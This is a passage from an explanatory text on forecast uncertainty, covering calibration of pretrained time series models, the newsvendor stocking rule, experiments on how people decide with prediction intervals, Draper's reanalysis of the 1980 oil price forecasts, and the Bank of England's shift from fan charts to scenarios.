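The good results also apply only to fairly short horizons. The main tests went 64 steps ahead, which the models could forecast in one pass or a few. To forecast 256 steps ahead, some models have to use their own earlier forecasts as input, and all the models that did this were overconfident. The problem was worst when they forecast only 16 or 32 steps at a time, because they reused their output more often. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast long horizons without this step, tended to be better calibrated.

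*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) reaches a less favourable conclusion. It tested 14 pretrained models on 55 combinations of dataset and sampling frequency and measured calibration in three ways. The first, pooled error, counts outcomes from all horizons together, as Adler and colleagues did. The second calculates the error at each horizon and then averages the results. The third also checks whether each quantile is accurate for both high and low forecasts. The table shows results for six of the models in percentage points.

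| Model | Pooled | By horizon | By horizon and forecast value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | 7.8 | 12.3 |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 | 11.6 |
| Chronos-Bolt-Base | 5.1 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 | 12.5 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 | 14.9 |
| Sundial-Base | 14.7 | 16.8 | 19.6 |

The two studies largely agree on the pooled measure. TiRex and Chronos-Bolt, which appear in both, have average errors of 5.6 and 5.8 points across Adler and colleagues' six datasets, close to the 5.0 and 5.1 in this table. The studies reach different conclusions mainly because they compare the models with different things. Adler and colleagues asked whether the pretrained models were better calibrated than older methods. The later study included no older methods and measured how much error remained once errors at different horizons, or for high and low forecasts, could no longer offset each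 other. It also included models that did much worse, such as Sundial, whose 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes.

The offsetting errors can be large. In one small Moirai model's forecasts of air pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below the 10% quantile. In a small Chronos model's forecasts of traffic congestion, 29% of speeds were above the 90% quantile. Both models' forecasts were too extreme, but opposite errors at the other end of the range kept average coverage close to nominal.

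However, part of the increase across the table is noise. Dividing the forecasts into smaller groups makes each group's coverage less certain, and any deviation counts as an error, even one due to chance. The researchers estimate that chance accounts for about half of the increase from the second measure to the third for TiRex and Chronos-Bolt. Among cases with at least 50 forecast dates, the difference between horizons was statistically significant in 86% and the difference between high and low forecasts in 69%, so most of the hidden errors are real, but the raw figures overstate their size.

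The researchers also tested whether a simple correction could repair the models. If 15% of past outcomes fell below a model's stated 10% quantile and 10% fell below its stated 6% quantile, the forecaster can use the 6% quantile as the new 10% quantile. The researchers learned such corrections from the earliest fifth of the forecasts and tested them on the rest. For example, on daily traffic data from Seattle, the correction raised the coverage of 90% intervals from 77% to 91%.

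On average, the correction reduced the pooled error by 37%, but the error by horizon by only 19% and the error by horizon and forecast value by 15%. The error by horizon fell in 62% of cases. A single correction moves the quantiles at every horizon in the same direction. For example, if 96% of outcomes lie below the 90% quantile one step ahead but only 84% do twelve steps ahead, lowering the quantile improves the one-step forecast but worsens the twelve-step forecast.

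The corrections reduced the pooled error by 67% when the researchers learned them from randomly chosen dates, compared with 37% when they used the earliest dates. A forecaster cannot use random dates in practice, because that requires outcomes from the period being forecast. The gap suggests that the models' calibration changed over time, so corrections based on old errors were partly out of date.

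## Using an interval to plan

The sales manager in Chatfield's example has to use a demand forecast to decide how much to stock. The simplest version of this decision is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must buy the day's papers in a single order before knowing how many customers will come. The seller loses money on every unsold copy and misses a profit on every copy that customers wanted but could not buy.

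### The stocking rule

Let cu be the cost of each unit by which the order is too small, and co the cost of each unit by which it is too large. A planner who is considering an order of q units can ask whether to add one more. If demand exceeds q, the extra unit saves cu. Otherwise it wastes co. If F(q) is the probability that demand is q or less, the extra unit is worth ordering as long as

cu × (1 − F(q)) > co × F(q)

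As q grows, the left side falls and the right side rises. The best order is where they are equal, which means

F(q) = cu/(cu + co)

The order should therefore equal the quantile of demand at the level cu/(cu + co), known as the critical ratio.

Suppose cu is 8, co is 2, and demand is normally distributed with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200. The critical ratio is 8/10, so the planner should order the 80% quantile, which is 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, or 1,168 units. For normal demand, the expected cost of the best order is (cu + co) × σ × φ, where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at the chosen quantile. This order has an expected cost of 10 × 200 × 0.280, or 560. The formula also holds for an order equal to the mean, so ordering the point forecast of 1,000 has an expected cost of 10 × 200 × 0.399, or 798. If cu were 2 and co were 8, the best order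 would be 832, below the point forecast.

The upper limit of the 80% interval, 1,256, would be too large an order because it is the 90% quantile. A cautious manager might order the upper limit of the 95% interval, 1,392, but the expected cost would be 803, slightly more than that of ordering the point forecast.

*Choice under uncertainty* applies the rule to a baker who makes bagels for 10 cents, sells them for $1.50 and gives away any left over. The critical ratio is 1.40/1.50, or 93%. With expected demand of 500 and a standard deviation of 80, the baker should make about 618. The chapter points out that the cost of a shortage is harder to measure than the cost of a surplus, because it depends on what disappointed customers do next. It cites a study of a mail-order business in which the indirect costs of a shortage, such as lost later orders, were almost twice the lost revenue. An error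 in the costs can matter as much as an error in the forecast. In the worked example, a true shortage cost of 24 a unit instead of 8 would raise the critical ratio to 92% and the best order to 1,285.

### What understated uncertainty costs

Suppose the standard deviation of 200 accounts only for random error, and parameter and model error raise the true figure to 300. Hyndman's results for exponential smoothing suggest a gap this size is realistic. The table shows how four possible orders would perform under each standard deviation.

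| Order | Meets demand (σ = 200) | Expected cost (σ = 200) | Meets demand (σ = 300) | Expected cost (σ = 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, the point forecast | 50% | 798 | 50% | 1,197 |
| 1,168, the stated 80% quantile | 80% | **560** | 71% | 875 |
| 1,256, top of the stated 80% interval | 90% | 607 | 80% | **840** |
| 1,392, top of the stated 95% interval | 97.5% | 803 | 90% | 919 |

The planner who orders 1,168 units expects to run out in 20% of seasons but runs out in 29%. The average shortage is 54 units instead of 22, and the expected cost is 875 instead of the budgeted 560.

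Only 35 of the extra 315 comes from ordering the wrong amount, because even the best order for a standard deviation of 300 costs 840. The other 280 comes from the additional uncertainty, and a wider interval would help a planner anticipate that cost but not avoid it. A correct interval is therefore useful mainly for budgeting and for deciding whether to pay for better information.

Ordering the wrong amount costs more when shortages are very expensive. If cu is 98 and co is 2, the critical ratio is 98%, and a planner who believes the standard deviation is 200 orders 1,411. If the true standard deviation is 300, shortages occur in about 9% of seasons instead of 2%, and the expected cost is 38% above that of the best order, a difference of about 546. The opposite mistake, planning for 300 when the true value is 200, adds only about 270 to the expected cost. A planner whose shortages are this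 expensive should therefore prefer an interval that is somewhat too wide to one that is too narrow.

The shape of the distribution matters less in the original example. *Newsvendor under Ambiguity and Misspecification* (2024) describes a solution that Scarf published in 1958 for a planner who knows only the mean and variance of demand. For each possible order, the planner finds the highest expected cost that any distribution with that mean and variance could produce, then picks the order for which this cost is lowest. With a standard deviation of 200, this gives an order of 1,150 and an expected cost of at most 800, whatever the distribution's shape. The order based on a normal distribution, 1,168, is almost as safe, with a maximum expected cost of 802. But these limits may not hold if the mean or variance is wrong, and according to the paper, a short record or a shift in demand can cause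 either error.

### Buffers, data and flexible plans

The 168 units above the point forecast are a buffer, which operations managers call safety stock. A buffer is the right protection against random error, which more data cannot reduce. It can also cover the other two sources of error if the planner includes them in the standard deviation, but the firm then pays for a larger buffer every season.

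Better data can reduce parameter error, and the firm can use the stocking rule to calculate what the reduction is worth. With a critical ratio of 80%, the expected cost of the best order is 2.8 times the standard deviation. Suppose the variance of 90,000 in the example consists of 40,000 from random error, 20,000 from parameter error and 30,000 from model error. If doubling the number of observations halved the variance from parameter error, the standard deviation would fall from 300 to 283, and the expected cost would fall by about 48 a season. The firm can compare this saving with the cost of a survey or a trial in a few shops.

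Until those data arrive, the planner should order slightly more. *Confidence-based Optimization for the Newsvendor Problem* (2012) describes work by Akcay and colleagues on a deliberately biased order that minimises expected cost when there is little demand history. For normally distributed demand, the formula with Student's t gives the size of the adjustment. If demand over ten past seasons averaged 1,000 with a standard deviation of 200, the order rises from 1,168 to 1,185 at a critical ratio of 80%, and from 1,411 to 1,503 at 98%.

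Gathering more data can mean using old data that no longer apply. Fernández-Palacios, Ceballos and Muñoz-Ocaña (2026), in *Beyond recency and magnitude*, studied a consumer goods company that set its safety stock from one year of forecast errors. They calculate that estimating a 98% service level to within two percentage points takes 188 order cycles, or three to four years. But barely 15% of the products had similar errors for three or more years. For about 90%, the errors had become less biased or less spread out, so the older errors overstated current uncertainty. The researchers attribute the improvement to learning.

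Their method measures how much each past error changes the whole distribution and removes those with disproportionate influence. In a simulation using the following year's demand, it met the service target with 5% to 23% less stock than other methods. The simulation covered only one company, whose forecasts were improving. Removing influential errors would be riskier where the disruptions that caused them could easily return.

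More observations of the same kind do little to correct model error, so a planner who suspects it should look for a plan that is easy to change. Suppose a firm thinks a new product is equally likely to sell like an earlier one with average demand of 700 or like another with average demand of 1,300, with a standard deviation of 200 in either case. If the firm has to order everything in advance, the best order is 1,351, with an expected cost of 987. If it can order 868 now and another 600 if early sales resemble those of the higher-selling product, the expected cost falls to 560. A supplier that allows the second order is therefore worth up to about 427 more a season to the firm. This idea is well established in operations management. *Forecast-Then-Optimize Deep Learning Methods* (2025) lists a 1996 paper on responding to early sales among the field's highly cited work.

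If the firm cannot wait, it has to decide how to treat the two possibilities. The order of 1,351 minimises the average cost, but it would cost 1,302 if average demand were 700 and 671 if it were 1,300. An order of 1,229 would cost about 1,060 in both cases, which is 73 more on average but avoids the worst result. Sarma, Hedayati and Kay (2025), in *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems*, review the arguments for each approach. Averaging treats disagreement between models as if it were ordinary chance, and its result depends on how many forecasts are available. Rules based on the worst case avoid these problems but can sacrifice much expected value to guard against a single implausible forecast.

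In experiments, Sarma and colleagues found that people shown several conflicting forecasts generally gave more weight to the worst one. But when most of the forecasts were close together, people tended to discount the outlier. This could be harmful, because the outlying model can account for much of the uncertainty, as it did in Draper's analysis of the Challenger data.

A planner can also choose the weights of a combined forecast based on the decisions it leads to. *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026) did this for Walmart sales and Royal Air Force spare parts, choosing weights for both forecast accuracy and stock costs. The combined forecasts were more accurate than individual models or simple averages and led to cheaper orders.

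### Why shared error limits pooling

Firms often reduce their buffers by keeping stock for many shops in one warehouse, because high demand in one shop can offset low demand in another. However, errors that all the forecasts share do not cancel, as in the earlier example of 100 products.

In this example, 16 shops each have a demand forecast of 1,000. Each forecast has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 200 and an error shared by all the shops with a standard deviation of 100. The table gives the total buffer needed for an 80% chance of meeting demand, either in each shop separately or from the warehouse.

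| Errors included | Separate stocks | One warehouse | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error only | 2,693 | 673 | 75% |
| Random and shared error | 3,011 | 1,506 | 50% |

For the warehouse, the random errors add up to a standard deviation of 4 × 200 = 800, while the shared error adds up to 16 × 100 = 1,600. If the planner ignores the shared error and holds a buffer of 673, the warehouse will meet total demand only 65% of the time. Adding more shops cannot raise the saving above 55%. A firm deciding whether to build a central warehouse therefore needs to know how much of its forecast error is shared, which the interval for a single shop does not show.

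### Do people make better decisions with intervals?

All these calculations assume that the planner uses the forecast correctly. Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson (2010), in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?*, tested whether people do. Participants set production levels to meet the following week's demand for a series of products. For some, making too little cost twice as much per unit as making too much, and for others the reverse was true. Each participant received a point forecast, a 50% interval or a 95% interval. The intervals did not improve the decisions, and they made people less likely to respond appropriately to the unequal costs.

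One explanation is that few people could work out the best production level from an interval unaided. When a shortage costs twice as much as a surplus, the critical ratio is two-thirds. Under a normal distribution, the best level is then 64% of the way from the centre of a 50% interval to its upper limit, but only 22% of the way for a 95% interval. Goodwin and colleagues suggest a simple rule of thumb that would lead to nearly optimal decisions with 85% intervals. There was also less to gain than in the worked example, where producing the mean costs 43% more than producing the best level. With normal demand, it costs only 10% more.

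People have trouble with this task even when they know the exact distribution of demand. In the two experiments in *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, participants ordered too few high-profit products and too many low-profit ones. Both errors move the order toward average demand. Practice may help, although earlier studies suggested otherwise. *Why We Get Inventory Wrong and How to Get It Right*, from Culverhouse College of Business, describes a newer paper co-written by the economist Cary Deck. According to that paper's title, experience minimises this pull toward the average.

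Splitting the decision into steps can also help. *Task Decomposition and Newsvendor Decision Making* compared people who ordered directly with people who separately gave a point forecast, an estimate of the uncertainty and a target service level. The separate steps could improve orders, but not reliably when the critical ratio was below 50% or demand was very uncertain. In those conditions, people tended to set the service level too high or make large random errors.

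### Weather decisions and trust

Experiments on weather decisions have been more encouraging. In the thesis *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc (2014) asked students to manage road salting over 120 simulated winter nights. Salting cost $1,000, and leaving the roads unsalted on a freezing night cost $6,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing exceeded one-sixth, or about 17%. Everyone saw a forecast temperature. Some also saw the chance of freezing as a percentage or as a number of days out of 100, and others saw advice on whether to salt, based on that threshold.

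The table shows how much the students trusted the forecasts and how much worse their choices were than the best policy, in expected dollars per night. The less accurate forecasts had errors twice as large.

| Information shown with the temperature | Loss, accurate forecasts | Loss, less accurate forecasts | Trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage chance of freezing | $91 | $355 | 2.6 |
| Days out of 100 | $89 | $320 | 2.8 |
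| Advice only | $127 | $459 | 2.2 |
| Nothing | $140 | $521 | 2.1 |

Among the 150 students who saw the accurate forecasts first, probabilities improved decisions and trust, and they helped most when the forecasts were less accurate. The format made no significant difference to either among the other 134 students. An early run of poor forecasts may have discouraged them from using the information at all.

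The students also did not calculate the right threshold. Of the 155 who saw probabilities, only two reported weighing the cost of salting against the penalty. Those who described a cut-off put it at about 30% on average. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students who saw percentages failed to salt on 65% of nights, compared with 51% for those who saw only a temperature. The students who saw percentages gained their advantage by salting less often when it was unnecessary and more often when freezing was more likely.

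LeClerc tested probabilities, but intervals have also helped people in weather tasks. *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users* reports three experiments in which people given intervals were more decisive and better at recognising unreliable forecasts than people given single temperatures. Those given single temperatures also expected a wider range of outcomes. This differs from the overconfidence of the executives who forecast share returns, perhaps because most people have seen many weather forecasts turn out wrong.

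Much of the disagreement with the production study probably comes from the different decisions involved. Someone deciding whether to issue a freeze warning only has to check whether 32°F lies inside the interval, while a production planner has to find a point within the interval that isn't marked.

### How the display affects the decision

Whether a limit lies inside the interval depends on the interval's nominal level. Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen (2026), in *Mixed Uncertainty in One View*, asked people to decide whether to shut off an electrical circuit before high winds could start a fire. Under the experiment's payoffs, a shut-off was worthwhile when the chance of winds above 50 mph exceeded 35%. Someone who shuts off the power whenever the interval crosses 50 mph will act once the chance of exceeding that speed reaches about 25% with a 50% interval, which is close to the 35% threshold,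 but only 2.5% with a 95% interval. This fits the earlier studies they cite, in which people made more cautious choices with 95% intervals than with 50% ones.

Some people do not recognise that a display shows uncertainty. *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users* (2021), a review from Joslyn's laboratory, describes a test of 80% intervals for daily high and low temperatures. When a bracket showed the interval, 36% of participants mistook its upper limit for the daytime high and its lower limit for the night-time low, despite a prominent key. Dashed lines, blurred ends and a key inside the graphic made no difference. When the researchers gave the same information in words, 94% identified the forecast temperatures correctly.

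Pictures can work better than words, though. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) asked 408 people to choose when to arrive at a bus stop, with rewards for time spent elsewhere and penalties for waiting. Like the stocking problem, this requires choosing a point in a distribution. The best display was a chart of 50 dots, each representing a 2% chance that the bus would arrive at the time marked. By the end of 40 decisions, people using it had expected payoffs of 97% of the maximum, about 5 percentage points more than people who saw only a single arrival time. Interval plots did less well than the dots. Sentences giving the chance that the bus would arrive at a certain time or later worked fairly well when that chance was 60% or 99%, but at 85% they were little better than a single arrival time.

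Dots make a quantile easy to find. To order the 80% quantile of demand from a chart of 50 dots, a planner would count ten dots from the right and order that quantity. No experiment described here tested this method for ordering stock, but it would address the difficulty that Goodwin and colleagues' participants faced. Leffrang and Müller (2025), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Time Series Forecasts*, call the earlier experiments inconclusive and see benefits in interval plots, but their study of 239 people measured how well users forecast rather than what they decided.

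A forecaster can also state in words how much to trust the model. Across three studies with 923 participants, Fygenson and colleagues found that labels such as "low" or "high" forecaster confidence changed decisions, even when shown alongside an interval. But the studies did not establish that the labels improved decisions, because the simulated winds followed the charted probabilities regardless of the label.

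Software could avoid most of these problems by calculating the order from the costs and the forecast distribution. LeClerc's results suggest that it should also show how it calculated the order. The students who received only advice had, in effect, the correct answer every night, but they did not know how the system had reached it. They trusted the forecasts no more than students without advice did, and their decisions were not significantly better.

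## Using intervals in scenario analysis

A scenario is a set of assumptions about the inputs to a forecast, such as a high oil price or a cut in taxes. A conditional forecast describes what would follow if those assumptions held. An unconditional forecast predicts what will happen, using everything the forecaster knows. Bernanke (2024) stresses in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* that forecasters do not have to believe the assumptions behind a conditional forecast.

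### Why each scenario needs its own interval

In an earlier version of the drift example, the yearly changes had a variance of 100, and the price of a raw material accounted for 36 of it. Suppose that a price one standard deviation above average lowers the change by 6. A firm considers three scenarios for next year's price. Fixing the price removes its share of the variance, which leaves a standard deviation of 8. Leaving parameter error aside, the conditional forecasts are:

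| Scenario | Point forecast of the change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Price 1.5 standard deviations above average | −5 | −21 to 11 |
| Average price | 4 | −12 to 20 |
| Price 1.5 standard deviations below average | 13 | −3 to 29 |

Without an assumption about the price, the interval is −16 to 24. Each scenario's interval is narrower because it leaves out uncertainty about the price, but it still includes uncertainty about everything else that affects the change.

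The spread between the three point forecasts, from −5 to 13, is not a prediction interval. With normal errors, it would contain the outcome only 63% of the time. If the firm had chosen milder scenarios, half a standard deviation either side of the average price, the spread would have been 1 to 7 and would have contained the outcome 24% of the time, although the uncertainty about next year would have been the same. If the price had no effect, the spread would be zero.

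A firm may care more about the difference between two scenarios than about either outcome. Here the high-price and low-price forecasts differ by 18. The year's other shocks would be the same under either price, so they cancel, and only the estimated effect of the price is uncertain. With 25 years of data, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 9 to 27. The firm can therefore be fairly sure that a high price would hurt, even though the intervals for the two scenarios overlap.

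### The oil price forecasts of 1980

In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University asked 43 economists and energy experts to forecast world oil prices up to 2020. They ran ten leading econometric models under twelve scenarios, which differed in assumptions such as oil supply, demand and economic growth. They described one of these, the "reference" scenario, as a plausible median case. In their summary they warned readers not to treat it as a forecast, but still concentrated on it. They concluded that the main uncertainty was how fast prices would rise, not whether they would.

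Draper worked out what oil price a reader would have inferred for 1986. Under the reference scenario, the ten models' forecasts averaged about $39 a barrel, and the differences between them implied a 90% range of $27 to $51. Other institutions published similar ranges, but the actual price was about $13. Draper cites an estimate that governments and companies invested $500 billion in the early 1980s based on such forecasts.

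The range of $27 to $51 reflected only the disagreement between models within one scenario. It gave the other eleven scenarios no weight, and it assumed that a model with the right inputs would have no error of its own. Draper added the missing sources as follows:

1. He gave the reference scenario a probability of 32%. Six scenarios that each changed one assumption got 8% apiece, and the other five, most of which combined several changes, got 4% apiece.
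2. He gave the ten models equal weight within each scenario. Their average forecasts for 1986 ranged from $29 in an "optimistic" scenario to $121 in one that combined a drop in production by the OPEC countries with demand that responded little to price.
3. The forum had not estimated how far the price might differ from a model's forecast under the right scenario. He tried standard deviations from 5% to 30% of each forecast and used 25% for his main result.
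4. He simulated 100,000 prices, drawing from each combination of scenario and model in proportion to its weight.

The simulated prices had a mean of about $46 and a variance of 895. The earlier split into variance within and between models has three parts here: 354 came from differences between scenarios, 363 from differences between models within a scenario, and 178 from prediction error. In the reference scenario, the variance between models was only about 64. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the simulated prices were about $20 and $92.

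The actual price of $13 was still below that range, and even below the 1st percentile of about $14. Draper argues that the wider distribution at least made such a price conceivable, and that people who had seen it would have hedged more. But the lower limit fell by only $7, from $27 to $20, while the upper limit rose by $41. The $121 scenario had a weight of 4% but accounted for about half of the total variance. Anyone who hedged according to this distribution would have prepared mainly for high oil prices.

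The weights and the size of the prediction error were also Draper's own assumptions. He tried other weights and found similar results. Two sets he lists would give total variances of roughly 720 and 1,030. He made these choices after the price had collapsed, although he points out that all the information he used was available in 1980.

He also notes that one of the neglected scenarios was rather like what happened. Even so, the lowest of the twelve average forecasts, $29, was more than twice the actual price of $13, so a planner who looked only at the scenarios' point forecasts would have been surprised. Allowing for Draper's 25% prediction error and the disagreement between models, a 95% interval for the "optimistic" scenario would have been about $12 to $46, which just includes the actual price. The 95% interval for the reference scenario, about $14 to $64, just misses it.

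### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Draper's main argument for weighting scenarios is that decision makers wanted to know the likely price of oil, not the likely price if the reference scenario came true. Someone who assigns no explicit weights and plans for one scenario alone has in effect given the others a probability of zero. Many decisions also need the weights. In the earlier example of a new product with two possible levels of average demand, the firm could find the cheapest order only because it considered the two levels equally likely.

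Some users of the oil forecasts preferred not to use weights. Hoyler (1983), in *Forecasting Models for Energy Policymaking*, advised the US Department of Defense that respected forecasts differed too widely for it to rely on them alone. Models could still show which conclusions followed from which assumptions. Hoyler therefore recommended two long-range models based on different assumptions about how the oil market worked, along with models of supply disruptions to help the department hedge against such disruptions.

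Scenario planners have a more general objection. In *Limits to oil pricing* (1992), Austvik argued that oil forecasts had a poor record because they mostly extended past trends. Such forecasts are dangerous because they do well in stable periods, so people trust them just before a major shift. To deal with uncertainty that can't be removed, he proposed working out the limits within which the price could stay for long.

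For the 1990s, he put the lower limit at $15 to $20 a barrel and the upper limit at $30 to $40, in 1992 prices. Below the lower limit, he reasoned, producers would lose income without driving many more competitors out of business, and importing countries could raise their oil taxes. Above the upper limit, buyers would use less oil or switch to other fuels. Prices could cross either limit for a time but would eventually return to the range between them.

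This kind of range is hard to check. Oil averaged only about $13 a barrel in 1998, or roughly $11 in 1992 prices. Austvik had allowed for temporary departures but did not say how often to expect them, so it is unclear whether one such year in a decade counts against his limits. He thought forecasters could still use probabilities, once the limits were set, to judge where between them the price would most likely be.

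Another difficulty is that a scenario usually describes one exact path, which has almost no chance of occurring. Draper's 4% probability for the $121 scenario makes sense only if that scenario stands for a group of similar futures and the twelve groups together cover everything that could happen. The forecaster has to decide where one group ends and the next begins, and the data may offer little guidance.

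Readers may supply their own probabilities when scenarios are published without them. The energy experts' warning did not stop people from using the reference scenario as a forecast. In *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026) passes on a similar concern from the economist Charles Goodhart that people may wrongly assume the middle scenario is the most likely if there is an odd number of them. Taylor, a member of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets UK interest rates, suggests giving the public some guidance on how likely different scenarios are.

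Financial markets can sometimes provide that guidance. Taylor reports that the bank's staff used the prices of energy options to place the energy prices in one severe scenario at roughly the 95th percentile. This percentile applies only to energy prices, not to the inflation that might result from them, which also depends on wages, demand and interest rates. Option prices can also overstate the probability of a bad outcome, because buyers pay extra for protection against it.

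### Fan charts and the Bernanke review

The Bank of England introduced fan charts in the 1990s. Bernanke dates their introduction to 1992, while Continuum Economics' *BoE Forecast Report* dates it to 1996. The shaded bands of a fan chart usually widen with the forecast horizon. In the bank's current version, the darkest band should contain 30% of outcomes and the whole fan should contain 90%.

The forecast at the centre of the fan is conditional on assumptions, for example that interest rates will follow the path implied by market prices and that the government will carry out only the policies it has announced. Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, describes how this can mislead readers. In February 2021 the bank projected high unemployment partly because it had to assume that a government wage-support scheme would end, although people widely expected an extension. In August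 2022 it projected high inflation and a long recession because it assumed, as few others did, that the government would do nothing more about household energy bills.

The width of the fan, by contrast, comes from past forecast errors, which include the effects of wrong assumptions about energy prices and government policy. The fan is therefore too wide for a conditional forecast. If the bank drew the same fan around a scenario with fixed energy prices, it would include uncertainty about those prices that the scenario had removed. In the raw-material example, this would mean using a standard deviation of 10 instead of 8.

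The bank commissioned Bernanke's review in 2023, after large forecast errors. He found that other central banks' forecasts had deteriorated to a similar degree, mainly because of global shocks. He nevertheless recommended abolishing the fan charts, for three main reasons. First, the committee adjusted the charts' width and skew with little or no explicit analysis, which gave a false impression of precision. Second, it did not systematically adjust the inflation, growth and unemployment charts together, although the three variables are linked. Third, the public paid little attention to the charts and the media rarely showed them.

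In their place, he proposed publishing the record of past errors, an analysis of recent ones and a discussion of the main risks. He also recommended regular scenarios to compare interest-rate policies, estimate the harm particular risks could cause, test what would happen if the committee misunderstood the economy, and find the sources of past errors.

His first objection applies to the committee's adjustments rather than to intervals themselves. He calls the distribution of past errors a defensible starting point, though it does not account for changes in the economy or in the forecasting process. His second objection is harder to resolve, because consistent charts would need hundreds of simulations with different combinations of shocks, which he considers impractical for the bank. A simple model can produce thousands of paths in seconds, but the bank's forecast combined several models with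 human judgement, and some of its software was out of date.

Taylor defends the fan chart because it reminded people that point forecasts are fragile. He thinks its reputation suffered because the central forecast and the skew were sometimes wrong, and that removing the chart does not remove the uncertainty.

### What the Bank of England publishes in 2026

The Bank of England said in 2024 that it would accept all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations, according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*. Reuters' *Bank of England to explain rates decisions in more detail from November* (2025) describes a new section on risks and scenarios in the bank's quarterly report. In February 2026 the bank published a central projection along with scenarios.

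The Bank of England's April *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published after conflict in the Middle East had raised energy prices, gave three scenarios instead of a central projection. Inflation peaked at a little over 3½% in Scenarios A and B, and at over 6% in Scenario C. Scenario C assumed much higher energy prices and stronger second-round effects, which occur when companies and workers respond to inflation by raising other prices and wages.

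The scenarios changed energy prices and second-round effects at the same time, so readers could not tell how much each one contributed. Taylor filled in the missing combinations of three energy price paths and three strengths of second-round effects, for a total of nine scenarios. Energy prices explained most of the differences in the first year, while second-round effects mattered more in the second and third. However, a chart with nine lines is much harder to read than one with three.

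The central projection had returned by July. The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) for November projects that inflation will reach about 5% in mid-2027, well above the peaks in Scenarios A and B and well below the peak in Scenario C. The Bank had not presented any of the April scenarios as a forecast, so this does not make them wrong. But a business that treated them as a complete list of possibilities would have prepared for too little inflation or too much.

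The November report has a central projection and two scenarios. They give the following rates of inflation:

| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 | End of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central projection | 3.8% | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| Adverse inflation | 4.0% | 5.5% | 3.0% | 2.2% |
| Weaker demand | 3.8% | 3.6% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The bank still publishes fan charts, which Bernanke wanted to abolish, but only around the central projection. It bases their width on its forecast errors since 2004, excluding those from the pandemic. It no longer skews the charts to show which risks it considers larger, which was one of the adjustments Bernanke criticised. The scenarios now give some of that information. At the end of 2027, inflation is 1.5 percentage points above the central projection in the adverse scenario but only 0.4 points below it in the weaker-demand scenario. However, the scenarios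 have no probabilities attached, so these distances do not show whether high inflation is more likely than low inflation.

All three paths in the table assume the same interest rates, although the bank would probably raise rates further if the adverse scenario came true. In one of its simulations, rates in that scenario are on average 0.7 points higher than in the matching simulation for the central projection. The 3.0% inflation at the end of 2028 therefore depends on the bank not reacting. Bernanke warns that scenarios without a policy response overstate the harm a risk would do.

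### What scenarios can and cannot replace

Unlike an interval, a scenario explains why an outcome might occur. A company can prepare for a long rise in energy prices by fixing the price of its gas, and for weak demand by delaying a new factory, but it cannot learn which of these to consider from a fan chart based on past errors. A scenario can also include an event that has never happened and so is missing from any record of errors. In Central Banking's *BoE’s scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*, former members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee say that the approach suits very uncertain times.

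Three paths are not enough to calculate the probability that inflation will exceed 4%. No one can check their coverage either, because the Bank of England has not said what share of outcomes should fall between them. Continuum Economics points out that the Federal Reserve and Sweden's central bank already used tools such as alternative scenarios but made similar errors to the Bank of England during the recent inflation. This is a good reason not to expect scenarios to make forecasts more accurate. They are mainly meant to help people prepare for errors, a benefit that is harder to measure than accuracy.

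Forecasters can still test a conditional forecast by rerunning the model with the inputs that occurred. Taylor cites the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), which did this and found that changes in energy prices and other global factors explained much of the bank's largest inflation error, in late 2022. He compares blaming the forecasters for that part of the error to grading students' homework with the answers to a different assignment. This reasoning is fair when testing the model, but energy prices were part of the uncertainty for a household budgeting for 2022, and a useful interval would have had to allow for them.

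Scenarios also depend on the forecast they are meant to replace. Taylor argues that each scenario is a change from a baseline, whether or not the forecaster publishes that baseline. If the baseline for inflation is one percentage point too low, scenarios built by adding to or subtracting from it will usually be about one point too low as well. This is another shared error, and adding more scenarios does not reduce it.

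These limits are a reason to publish scenarios alongside an unconditional interval and to indicate how extreme their assumptions are. In the raw-material example, the firm could report the overall interval of −16 to 24 and say that there is about a 7% chance of a price at least 1.5 standard deviations above average. If the price were exactly at that level, the interval would be −21 to 11. Readers could then judge how unusual the high-price scenario is and how uncertain the outcome would still be if it happened.
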